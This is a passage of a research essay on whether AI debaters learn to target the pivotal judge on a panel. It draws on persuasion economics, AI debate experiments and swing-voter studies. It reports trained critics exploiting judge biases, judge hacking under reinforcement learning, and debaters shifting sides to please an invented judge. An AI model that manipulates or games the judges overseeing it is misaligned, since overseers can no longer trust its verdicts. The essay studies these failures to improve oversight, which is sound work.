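| Effect of the ban | Chance | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 30% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| No effect | 10% | −1 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
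| Lasting damage to trade | 60% | −4 | −2 | −0.3 |

All three judges want the ban only if it will clean the air. Judge C would risk the ban without any evidence, but A and B would not. A strongly dislikes damage to trade but can tolerate a pointless ban, whereas B dislikes the two almost equally.

The sender can issue two kinds of favourable report. The first rules out damage to trade. Out of 100 cases, the sender issues it in all 10 where the ban would do nothing and in 10 of the 30 where it would clean the air. Judge A then breaks even and votes yes with C (in these models, indifferent voters side with the sender). The second report rules out a pointless ban. The sender issues it in the other 20 clean-air cases and in 10 of the cases where the ban would damage trade. Judge B then breaks even and votes yes with C. The ban passes in 50 of the 100 cases. Judge A loses heavily when B and C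 pass the ban, and B loses when A and C pass it. A and B would both have done better to reject the ban without hearing any evidence.

Alonso and Câmara show that under simple majority rule, a majority of voters can never benefit from this kind of influence if the sender cares only about winning and the proposal would have failed without the evidence. If a majority were benefiting, the sender could make the evidence favor the proposal in a few more cases where it is bad for them and still keep their votes.

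They propose requiring more votes. Under unanimity every judge has a veto, so a favourable report must convince all of them at once. In the neighbourhood example, the ban then never passes. In the table's example, the proposal passes in 45 cases instead of 50, and no judge is worse off. More generally, when voters rank the outcomes in the same order and would reject the proposal without further evidence, a majority of them do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. If they would also agree once they knew the truth, unanimity is best for all of them. Requiring more votes helps because the sender must supply better evidence. But when voters would disagree even with full information, it can also block proposals that most of them would want.

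This remedy only works if a status quo stands when the proposal gets too few votes. Many AI debates have no status quo, because the debaters defend rival answers and neither is the default. A developer who required four votes out of five would have to decide what happens after a vote of three to two.

The case for supermajorities also changes when judges can look into the question themselves. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) cites Nicola Persico's earlier result that large majority rules discourage committee members from gathering their own information. Akkar's model includes both a lobbyist and members who can investigate with some effort. The best arrangement in this model is to let the most demanding member decide alone, since the lobbyist must then supply enough evidence to satisfy that person. But Akkar assumes that the members agree on which policies are good. If they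 disagree, the same arrangement would impose one judge's values on the rest.

### Private messages and a shared transcript

When everyone sees the same evidence, a sender who aims at the median convinces some voters more than necessary. In the example of three judges who need 67%, 75% and 80% certainty, this happens to the first judge. With private messages, the sender can convince that judge only as much as needed, and so win over the third judge some of the time. By Chan and colleagues' formulas, this raises the proposal's chance of passing from 67% to 69%, a gain of less than three percentage points. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), the later version of their paper, assumes that voters personally lose something by voting for the proposal, and again finds that private messages raise its chance of passing.

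In other cases the difference is total. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, describe an election with seven voters and three equally likely states of the world. The sender's candidate needs four votes. Six of the voters form three pairs, and each pair gains from the candidate in only one state:

| Voters | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
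| 1 and 2 | +½ | −1 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | +½ | −1 |
| 5 and 6 | −1 | −1 | +½ |
| 7 | +½ | +½ | +½ |

The sender learns the state and privately advises four voters to support the candidate. These are the three voters who gain and one of the other four, chosen at random.

Voter 1 always receives this advice in state A and a quarter of the time in each of the other states. On receiving it, voter 1 puts the chance of state A at 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. The expected gain is ⅔ × ½ − ⅓ × 1, which is zero, so voter 1 follows the advice. The same holds for the other five voters in the pairs, and voter 7 supports the candidate anyway, so the candidate gets four votes every time.

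With a public message the candidate always loses. Voter 7's support is certain, but the sender needs three more votes, which must come from at least two pairs. Each pair must be at least two-thirds sure of its own state, and no single message can make two states each two-thirds likely. Publishing the private advice would not help either, because everyone could infer the state from which pair the sender had advised in full, and the randomly chosen fourth voter would switch sides.

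The judges in an AI debate normally read one transcript, so a debater is like the public sender. That rules out the seven-voter scheme but not the neighbourhood trick, where each judge needed only a 48% chance of gaining and one message could satisfy two of them. A shared transcript therefore protects a panel best when its members are hard to satisfy. A developer would weaken that protection by letting judges question the debaters separately, or by giving each judge their own summary. Letting the judges share what they were told restores it, since Chan and colleagues find that private messages have no advantage once voters can freely share them.

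A shared transcript may also make the best strategy harder to find. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best private scheme, but shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the best public one unless P = NP. But this is a worst-case result about problems that grow without limit. With three judges and a few relevant facts, a debater could find a good public strategy by trial and error.

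### Persuading one voter more than necessary

Private messages have a further weakness, which Kerman and colleagues show with their car ban example. Sending each committee member an independent version of the slanted study lowers the ban's chance of passing from 60% to 58%, while coordinating the messages raises it to 75%. In the coordinated scheme, the government sends all three members a favourable report when the ban is beneficial. When the ban is harmful, it sends a favourable report to exactly two members with probability 9/14, and otherwise to none. Each member who receives a favourable report still thinks the ban is 50% likely to be beneficial, and votes yes.

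But a member who thinks about the other votes should vote no. If the ban is beneficial, the other two will pass it anyway. This member's vote decides the result only when exactly one of the others has a favourable report, which happens only when the ban is harmful. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

The government can avoid this problem by persuading one more member than it needs. Then no single vote decides the result, so no member has a reason to vote against what they believe. Kerman and colleagues prove that, when more than one opposing vote is needed to block a proposal, this is the sender's best scheme among those that still work when members consider whether their own vote will matter. On a committee of three, it requires persuading everybody, so the government does no better than the 60% it gets with a public study. On a committee of five that starts with one-third confidence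 in the proposal, a public message succeeds 67% of the time and a private scheme that persuades four members succeeds 75% of the time. If the members never think about the other votes, persuading only three of them succeeds 89% of the time.

This complicates using pivot probability to choose whom to target, because a sender who coordinates several votes can decide the outcome even though no single voter is ever pivotal. A record of verdicts won by wide margins therefore does not prove that nobody steered the panel.

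The curse matters less in an AI debate. Judges who share a transcript have no private reports to draw inferences from, and most set-ups ask judges for their own opinion. On a question of value, learning that the other judges are evenly split also gives a judge little reason to doubt their own priorities.

### Targeting the other side's supporters

Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, find that campaigns may do best by sending content to groups that favour the opponent, which seems to contradict the usual advice about swing voters. In their model, the content prompts people to reflect on what they want, and a campaign can choose who sees it but not which way they will move.

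The result comes from assuming that people vote only if their preference for one candidate outweighs the cost of voting, and that low costs are more common than high ones, which Eldar and Hidir base on an empirical estimate. Most people with a clear preference will then vote anyway, so strengthening a supporter's preference raises their chance of voting by less than weakening it by the same amount lowers it. In one of their examples, a supporter has a 93.6% chance of voting for the campaign's candidate, and after one more piece of content that chance falls to 92.9% on average. If the same content goes to one of the opponent's supporters instead, the opponent's chance of getting that person's vote falls by the same amount on average. If high costs were more common than low ones, campaigns would do better to mobilise their own side.

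Judges on a panel have to vote, so this assumption does not hold for them. Eldar and Hidir also show that when voting is compulsory, the best target is the most centrist group among those that lean towards the opponent. A campaign can only lose votes when its own supporters reflect further and can only gain them when the opponent's do, and people near the centre are the most likely to switch sides. Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, similarly finds that lobbyists who can bribe legislators with different amounts pay the most to those slightly opposed to a bill.

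For a debater, this would mean prioritising a judge who leans slightly towards its opponent over one who already leans towards the debater. That judge will often be the median on a panel that the debater is narrowly losing. However, the campaigns in Eldar and Hidir's model maximise their margin of votes. When Eldar and Hidir consider small electorates and candidates who care only about winning, the probability that each voter is pivotal matters again. The turnout effect could also return if a developer allowed judges to abstain, because a debater could then benefit from leaving its opponent's supporters too unsure to vote.

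### A rival who can answer

Most of these models have a single sender, but a debater faces an opponent. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) model two rivals who buy legislators' votes in turn, and the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition. The cheapest winning coalition is then usually larger than a bare majority.

Suppose, for example, that five legislators have no view of their own and the second buyer has 60 to spend. If the first buyer pays only three of them, the second can pick up the two unpaid legislators for almost nothing and needs just one more, so the first must pay each of the three about 60, or 180 in total. If the first buyer pays four, the second has to win back two of them, so about 30 each is enough and the total falls to 120. Paying all five costs only about 100, or about 20 each, because the second buyer would have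 to win back three.

A debater who speaks first is in a similar position. If its victory rests on one judge, the opponent can devote its whole reply to that judge. The earlier calculation favoured concentrating on the undecided judge, but in that case neither debater could react to the other, and the remaining judges had largely made up their minds. A wider majority should help most when several judges are open to persuasion and the opponent has the last word. Its advantage also depends on whether persuading one judge uses up effort that could have gone to another. A passage about exemptions for disabled drivers does so if only one judge cares about them, but an argument that impresses the whole panel takes no extra effort per judge.

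*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that adding a rival can leave judges knowing more or less. It also identifies a condition under which competition cannot reduce what the senders reveal. Roughly, each sender must always be able to add to what the others have disclosed. Two debaters with opposite goals then have little room for strategic vagueness, because any uncertainty that helps one hurts the other, who can clear it up. In the neighbourhood example, the opponent would announce which neighbourhood stood to gain, and the ban would fail by two votes to one.

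Obfuscated arguments break this condition because an opponent who cannot find the flaw has nothing to add. The condition also fails when each side can speak only about its own proposal, though debaters can attack each other's answers. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), senders compete by disclosing the quality of their own proposals. They reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

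Real competitors also reveal less than the theory predicts. In the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two senders revealed more than a single sender, and the receiver earned more as a result, but the two senders still withheld some information.

### Which assumptions hold in a debate about values

A debater makes no commitment of the kind these economic models require. It chooses each statement as the debate unfolds and may say things that are false. But a trained AI debater has stable habits, and judges who learned how often its claims proved true could discount them much as the voters in these models do. On questions of value, however, judges may never find out that a debater misled them about what mattered.

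Alonso and Câmara note that voters would do better if they could commit to rejecting any proposal whose sender had not revealed everything, but a majority would break that commitment as soon as partial evidence favoured the proposal. In an AI debate, the developer could write such a rule into the judges' instructions, though enforcing it would still depend on each debater to expose what the other had left out.

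The models also assume that judges update correctly, which is doubtful. Liu and colleagues' human judges moved towards whichever side exploited their biases, which a judge who discounted slanted arguments would not have done. Such judges are easier to persuade than the models imply. Carro and colleagues' language-model judges hardly moved from the beliefs the researchers had given them, and judges like these are harder to persuade than the models imply.

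The senders in most of these models also know exactly what each voter stands to gain or lose, and the cleverest schemes depend on this knowledge. The judges in the neighbourhood example vote yes for an expected gain of 0.05, so a debater that slightly misjudged how much one of them disliked the ban would lose the vote. A debater with only a rough idea of the judges' views would do better to leave a margin for error, and would have less reason to assemble a different majority for every debate.

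The models fit value questions least well in their assumptions about what a judge is unsure of. Each has a true state of the world, such as whether a ban would damage trade, and persuasion works by controlling what voters learn about it. That covers the factual side of a car ban, but no study could reveal whether cleaner air is worth a loss of freedom. Eldar and Hidir come closest, since the unknown in their model is the voter's own preference, and each piece of content helps the voter work it out. On that view, a debater who targets a judge only for their vote still leaves that judge with a clearer idea of their own priorities.

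## Experiments with AI debaters and their judges

In the economic models, the persuader knows its audience and makes full use of that knowledge. Experiments with language models can test whether AI debaters do the same. Researchers told debaters about the judge in some experiments, trained models to win a judge's approval in others, and put judges on panels in one. No experiment described here combined all three, so each provides only part of the evidence for targeting.

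### Debaters that know about the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on questions without a right answer. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 on which each of four language models gave consistent answers when asked several times in different words. A typical dilemma is whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

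For each question, the researchers invented a judge whose character conflicted with the model's own view. If a model put duty above retribution, for example, its judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but competition did not consistently make them switch more. The two OpenAI models switched more when they faced an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more when they were the judge's only adviser.

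The experiment shows that models adapt to a judge, but not that adapting wins debates. The debaters' instructions described the invented judge, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decided the debates, was instructed to be objective and never played that character. A debater trying to please a vindictive judge was therefore arguing before a supposedly impartial one. Carro and colleagues leave open how a debater's choice of side affects its win rate.

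All four models did better when they argued for their own view. But in a separate comparison of individual arguments, a GPT-5 model that didn't know the debaters' views rated the arguments against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The models may have done better on their own side simply because the judge agreed with them from the start. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If so, a model that switched sides to suit the invented judge was moving away from the real judge's opinion. A plausible but wrong description of a judge may therefore be worse for a debater than no description.

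When one debater could read the other's argument before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. This fits the earlier point that a rival who speaks last can undo a victory that depends on one judge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* includes a better test of the benefit, because its judges held the views that the debaters read about. Each simulated judge imitated a real participant, and the debaters saw that person's profile in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The judges reached the right verdict 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't, a gap that chance could easily produce in a few hundred debates.

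Knowing the judge may still help a debater despite this result. Both debaters saw the profile, so their gains from it would largely cancel, as they do when both sides push the same judge equally hard. The judges' accuracy would change only if the profile helped the truthful debater more or less than its opponent. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to give the profile to only one debater and count its wins.

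In the same study, simulated judges were poor substitutes for the people they imitated. After reading the same debates, they agreed with those people 66% of the time, no better than the 68% for a model given no profile. Guessing would have produced about 50%. A debater that practised on simulated copies of a panel would learn something about how people vote, but perhaps little about how the panel's members differ.

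### What training does to a single judge

A debater that only reads a description of a judge has to guess what will persuade that judge, but training lets it find out by trial and error. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as judge. They kept the answer key out of the training so they could use it to check when the judge's approval didn't match the truth.

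When the model trained without an opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution before the judge voted. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by learning from a fallible judge.

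That is encouraging for debate, but it depended on restraining the critic. In early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting a bias in the judge, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words per critique restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. They also acknowledge that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error. They contrast their findings with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters at about the same time and found that accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge.

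The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, and told others to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, both kinds of critic behaved the same way, because both were rewarded for defeating the solution. This suggests that a developer could not prevent targeting just by asking debaters to address the whole panel. If addressing one judge won more debates, training would probably override the request.

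In this experiment, the researchers asked the same judge model for eight verdicts on every debate and rewarded each debater with its share of them, so winning six out of eight earned 0.75. Although this resembles a panel vote, all eight verdicts come from one model with one set of leanings, so there is no median judge to persuade.

The reward was also based on vote share rather than on winning a majority, which matters for targeting. The critic developed a habit of raising minor objections that occasionally won it a few votes but rarely a majority. Rewarding vote share may have helped preserve that habit, since those votes would usually have earned nothing under a majority rule.

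In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit its flaws, however intelligent the source, unless something in the training prevents it. A panel with the same members in every debate is also a fixed source of reward. Since the trained model later answers without a debate, any habit of targeting a pivotal judge would appear in its ordinary answers.

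The speed of judge hacking seems to depend heavily on the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 combinations of model and judge. Each run used one judge and no opposing debater. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, but the judge's approval rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. In one, approval rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

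Judges that could better tell right answers from wrong ones before training resisted it better. Size predicted resistance poorly across model families. On Wang's scale, where 0 is a judge's initial rate of accepting wrong answers and 1 means it accepts all of them, judges of similar size from three families ended between 0.37 and 0.85.

Kenton and colleagues had suggested that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang's results cast doubt on the idea that this gap determines how soon hacking occurs. In one planned comparison, the judge that was stronger relative to its model was hacked 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's ability.

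Most of the judges reached 0.3 on Wang's scale within a few dozen training steps. The averages for the combinations ranged from 13 to 49 steps of 64 answers each, so training needed roughly 800 to 3,200 answers to find a substantial weakness. Learning which of three judges is pivotal might take longer, because targeting that judge can bring a much smaller advantage than exploiting a judge who accepts almost anything.

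Differences between judges matter more on a panel than when one judge works alone. A debater needs two votes out of three, so if it can exploit each judge separately, the panel is only about as robust as its second-weakest member. But an argument that fools one judge may put another off. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wang measured this, because each training run used a single judge.

Their results also come from mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or mere plausibility. Such questions also have no answer key to show when judges have been misled.

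### Which judges change their minds

Targeting also depends on finding a judge who can be persuaded, and the earlier calculations assumed that undecided judges change their views the most. The best evidence on this from AI debate comes from the human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who doubted vaccines and masks. Members of these groups judged 448 debates about specific factual claims.

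Mainstream judges and sceptics responded almost equally to debate. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. About 24% of mainstream judges' verdicts and 28% of sceptics' verdicts changed during the debate. The paper also compares debate with advice from a single AI system, and there it reports a much larger benefit for mainstream judges (15.2 percentage points) than for sceptics (4.7). This difference arises mostly because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate.

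How sure the judges were mattered more than which side they were on:

| Confidence before the debate (0–100) | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 13.1% |

Among judges who began with the wrong answer, those with low confidence switched almost twice as often as those with high confidence, as p(1 − p) predicts. But judges who began with the right answer seldom switched, however unsure they were. Unsure judges were therefore easier to move towards the truth than away from it. On a question of value, neither debater has this advantage, so it isn't clear which group better predicts how judges would respond.

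The evidence about unsure judges is also limited. The paper's significance tests compare debate with the single adviser at each confidence level, but do not compare the levels with one another. The percentages in the low-confidence row are consistent with a sample of only 30 verdicts.

In their later study of panels, Carro and colleagues found a similar but weaker tendency. Human judges who began with low confidence improved their accuracy by about four percentage points more than confident judges did, under each of the three cutoffs the researchers used to separate the two groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

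Accuracy gains differed more by judges' general beliefs. Judges who began with a false belief about the topic gained 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for those who began with a true one, mostly because the first group had more errors to correct. Among judges who initially chose the wrong answer, 36% of those with a false general belief and 33% of those with a true one switched to the right answer. A debater would have found these two groups about equally responsive to a good argument, although both were small.

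Having an opponent made a far larger difference. About half of Rahman and colleagues' judges who had initially chosen the right answer gave it up when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. After a debate, the figure was between 12% and 20%, depending on confidence. An appeal aimed at one judge should likewise be much less persuasive when an opponent can reply to it, at least on questions of fact.

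A judge's initial confidence is also a poor guide to how open the judge will be later. In Carro and colleagues' single-judge debates, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100. It rose more, from 57 to 73, among people who heard from a single adviser and became no more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked people to check an AI system's answers through online research. Participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. If a debater targets a judge who seems undecided at the start, that judge may settle on an answer before the debater's last turn.

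How AI judges respond to debate depends on the model as well as the belief. Carro and colleagues prompted several models to hold the same false beliefs. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. A debater who knew only that a judge held a false belief could not have predicted whether a good argument would correct it or entrench it.

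### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers afterwards grouped participants who had read the same debate into 72 voting panels of three, whose members never met, and counted their votes.

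The majority chose the correct statement on 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements were statistically significant and support the idea of debate-by-jury on factual questions. They do not show that weighting votes is better than counting them equally, since the two methods differed by a net two panels out of 72 after the debate.

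The improvement is close to what pivot probabilities predict. About 19.9% of the individual judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 6.9% switched the other way, a net gain of 13 percentage points per judge. When three judges are each about equally likely to vote either way, each is pivotal about half the time. Panel accuracy should therefore rise by about 3 × 0.5 × 13, or 19.5 percentage points, and it rose by 19.4. With only 72 panels, a match this close is partly luck, but it suggests that treating votes as independent is a reasonable approximation when people judge a debate separately.

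The makeup of the panel mattered at least as much as the debate. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time when most members had begun with a true general belief, but only 41.7% of the time when most had begun with a false one, even though the debate had more than doubled accuracy in the latter case. The debaters could not exploit this difference because they did not know the judges' beliefs.

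Discussing the debate did not improve people's accuracy. In a separate experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading. Individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although confidence continued to rise. A debater facing human judges may therefore be able to predict the final result well from how the judges would vote immediately after the debate.

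### Changing one judge on a panel

With AI judges, Carro and colleagues could control the makeup of each panel. They assigned each judge a true or false belief and built two panels for each debate, identical except for one member. On panels of three, one judge held the true belief, another held the false belief, and the third held the true belief on one panel and the false belief on the other, giving a 2–1 majority in each direction. On panels of seven, six judges were evenly divided and the seventh created a 4–3 majority in the same way.

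Of the designs in these studies, this one comes closest to testing the pivotal judge, because it holds the debate and the other judges fixed while changing the judge who should break the tie. In one set of three-judge panels, the majority was right after 92.6% of debates when two members held the true belief. The average across both versions was 49.0%, which implies that the majority was right only about 5% of the time when two members held the false belief. Changing one judge's belief therefore changed the panel's accuracy by about 87 percentage points.

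The pivot formula gives nearly the same answer. With the accuracies of 97% and 4% given earlier, two of the judges split in 93% of debates. Changing the third judge's belief raises that judge's accuracy by 93 percentage points, from 4% to 97%. Multiplying 0.93 by 0.93 gives an expected change of about 87 points in the panel's accuracy.

But the researchers changed this judge by rewriting its instructions, which a debater cannot do. The arguments themselves tended to push judges with true and false beliefs alike further towards the belief they were assigned. Before the debate, judges assigned the true belief were 91.2% accurate, and those assigned the false one were 10.9% accurate.

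Larger panels were not reliably more accurate. After the debate, majority voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 55.3% and 62.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is partly due to the design, in which half of the panels had a majority that held the false belief. If judges nearly always vote with their beliefs, overall accuracy stays near 50% regardless of panel size.

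Adding more settled judges to a panel also does little to make the middle judge less important. If six settled judges are evenly divided and vote independently, a seventh judge's vote still decides 82% of debates. Adding settled judges in balanced opposing pairs therefore protects much less against targeting than adding undecided judges does.

Discussion affected AI judges more than it affected people. On three-judge panels built from a single model, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%. A debater that won the middle judge could therefore gain the third vote during discussion, and the unanimous result would hide how narrow its victory had been.

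Requiring judges to agree sometimes overturned an existing majority. On panels where most judges held the true belief, the requirement lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% because some panels switched to the wrong answer. A debater that had lost the vote by one judge could still win if its remaining supporter argued well. Discussion thus gives debaters a second reason to care about particular judges, since a judge who argues effectively for their side may be worth more than a single vote.

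### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained debaters on the majority verdicts of a panel whose members' leanings were known in advance. Their focus on accuracy helps explain this. Carro and colleagues point out that topics on which people hold strong opinions often have no answer key, so an experimenter cannot tell whether a debate has improved anyone's judgement. They plan to study such questions separately. An experimenter could test targeting without an answer key by measuring how often a debater wins and how far each judge moves.

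Existing designs supply most of what an experiment on targeting would need. A researcher could build a panel of three simulated judges with different values and record how each votes on a range of value questions before any debate. The researcher would then train one debater on the panel's majority verdict and another on the share of votes it receives, the kind of reward Kenton and colleagues used. If a majority rule encourages targeting, the debater trained on verdicts should move the middle judge more, and the outer judges less, than the other debater does. It should also win more often when the two debate each other.

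A debater that wins more often might have learned to target the middle judge, or it might have learned to argue better in general. To check, the researcher could replace the middle judge with one who has different concerns, much as Carro and colleagues changed one member's belief. The debater should then lose some of its advantage if it had learned to target the original judge, but keep it if its arguments had improved in general.

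The judges would have to be more open to persuasion than those on the 2026 panels, whose views were nearly fixed. The experiment would also need a final round before human judges, because simulated judges agree with the people they imitate only about two thirds of the time. Both debaters would need the same information about the panel, so that any difference between them came from the reward.

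## Do swing voters move more than others?

The formula for choosing which judge to persuade assumes that people close to even odds respond most to an argument. Political campaigns assume the same about voters, and spent more than $2.6 billion trying to reach persuadable ones in the 2012 US presidential cycle, according to *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016). Surveys and experiments only partly support this assumption. The few voters who change their minds during a campaign tend to come from the middle, but most people in the middle don't respond to any given message, and campaigns struggle to predict which ones will.

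### Undecided, moderate and persuadable voters

Mayer (2008) defines a swing voter as someone who could go either way because they aren't so committed to one candidate that persuasion would be futile. He places voters on a scale that starts at −100, for people who consider the Democratic candidate dramatically better than the Republican, with swing voters near the middle. In *Finding the swing voter*, Swasey treats each vote as probabilistic, much as the earlier calculations did for judges.

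Pollsters often ask the simpler question of whether people have made up their minds. *Who Are the Swing Voters In 2020?* (Goddard, 2019) describes a survey taken the year before a presidential election, in which 63% of voters were firm about their choice and 30% had not decided. Far fewer people switch parties. Political Wire's *The End of the Swing Voter* (2015) reports a finding by the political scientist Corwin Smidt that 10% to 15% of voters switched between presidential elections from the 1950s to the 1980s, but only about 5% did more recently. If both sets of figures are roughly right, most people who call themselves undecided a year ahead either return to their usual party or don't vote.

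Being undecided is also different from being moderate. A voter who wants much higher taxes and a near-total ban on abortion is not moderate on either issue, but may find it hard to choose between a Democrat and a Republican. Political scientists call such voters cross-pressured. A moderate, on the other hand, may have voted for the same party for forty years and plan to keep doing so.

Neither description shows that someone is persuadable, meaning that a message would change their vote. The cross-pressured voter might be persuadable if a campaign can get her to think about taxes instead of abortion on election day. But she may have already heard everything both campaigns have to say and choose on impulse in the voting booth. Her vote would then be hard to predict or influence.

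In Political Wire's *The New Swing Voter* (2025), the journalist Ron Brownstein reports that strategists in both parties now consider the key swing voters to be people who vote in some elections and not in others. A campaign can gain by influencing whether these people vote, without changing anyone's preference, but a debater can do this only if judges are allowed to abstain.

### Whether the swings are real

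Polls often show large swings during a campaign, which suggests that many voters are open to persuasion. Gelman and colleagues studied one of the best-known examples, the fall in Barack Obama's support after his first debate with Mitt Romney on 3 October 2012. Obama led 51% to 42% in a Pew Research poll in mid-September, but the two were tied at 46% in the next one, just after the debate.

The polls also asked how people had voted in 2008. The share who recalled voting for Obama fell from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had changed people's memories or the two polls had reached different kinds of people.

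Gelman and colleagues used a survey on the Xbox gaming platform that let them follow the same people over time. Before the debate, 83,283 people had answered at least once. Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to take part in the two weeks after it. The estimated drop in Obama's support was six percentage points when the researchers adjusted only for demographics, but two or three points when they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote. Only 3% of people changed their stated choice around the time of the debate, and only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney.

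Despite the paper's title, its results support the idea that people in the middle move more. The small change that remained came mostly from independents, moderates and people who had not voted in 2008, and most of Romney's new supporters had previously been undecided. However, these people were reacting to an event that dominated the news, so the study doesn't show that a campaign could have identified them beforehand and moved them with a message.

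A small number of voters who switch parties can still decide a close election. Catalist's *Just How Many Swing Voters Are There?* reports that shifts in the vote margin in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin between 2012 and 2016 came mostly from people who switched parties, not from changes in turnout. Other researchers put more weight on low turnout and third-party votes.

A debater that learns from past verdicts could make the same mistake as the pollsters. If the panel changes from one debate to the next, a run of wins might come from friendlier judges instead of better arguments. The debater would need to know who judged each debate to tell the difference.

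### How campaigns look for persuadable voters

American campaigns start from the voter file, a list of registered voters that shows which elections each person voted in. It doesn't show whom they voted for, and in many states it lacks their party. Campaigns therefore use statistical models to give each person scores, such as a support score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely they are to favour a candidate. They often treat people with scores near the middle as persuadable.

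But a voter can score 50 either because they are torn or because they made up their mind long ago and the model has too little information to tell which way. A debater that predicts how judges will vote has the same problem. It may give a judge a 50% chance of voting for the car ban only because it has little information about that judge, who may be impossible to persuade.

Better models can reduce this uncertainty. *Measuring Swing Voters with a Supervised Machine Learning Ensemble* (Hare and Kutsuris, 2023) combined several machine-learning methods to predict who would waver in the 2012 election. It counted people as swing voters if they had switched parties since 2008, or if they voted for the same party again but had been undecided or had planned to switch at some point in the campaign. About 13% of respondents met this definition. The combined model identified 57% of the swing voters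 among people it was not trained on, compared with 22% for a more conventional statistical model. It also helped predict swing voting in 2016 and 2020.

People's views on policy were essential to these predictions. The model did well partly because it could detect combinations of views that pull a person towards both parties, which simpler models tend to miss. This suggests a debater would learn more about a judge from their views on several related questions than from a single measure of how far they lean.

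But Hare and Kutsuris had survey answers from everyone in their study, while campaigns have them for only a small share of voters. They also predicted who would waver, and a voter may waver because of a recession or a scandal without responding to anything a campaign sends. To learn who responds to a message, a campaign has to send it to some people at random and compare them with similar people who didn't receive it. Predictions of who will waver have clearly improved, but there is much less evidence that anyone can predict which individual voters will respond to a message.

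### What campaign contact achieves

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) has the largest collection of such comparisons. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier studies of letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements with nine of their own. In all of them, real campaigns decided whom to contact and what to say.

For their own studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which is affiliated with the American trade union federation. It first recruited voters by mail for online surveys that covered many subjects, so that people wouldn't connect the questions with the campaign. Canvassers then visited these voters and delivered either a persuasive message or a placebo. The persuasive script asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Kalla and Broockman compared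 only people who had answered the door, since nobody else could have heard the message.

In the earlier studies, contact in the last two months of a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate the data allowed was one in 175. Working America's experiments found no effect either, although the organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary in Philadelphia.

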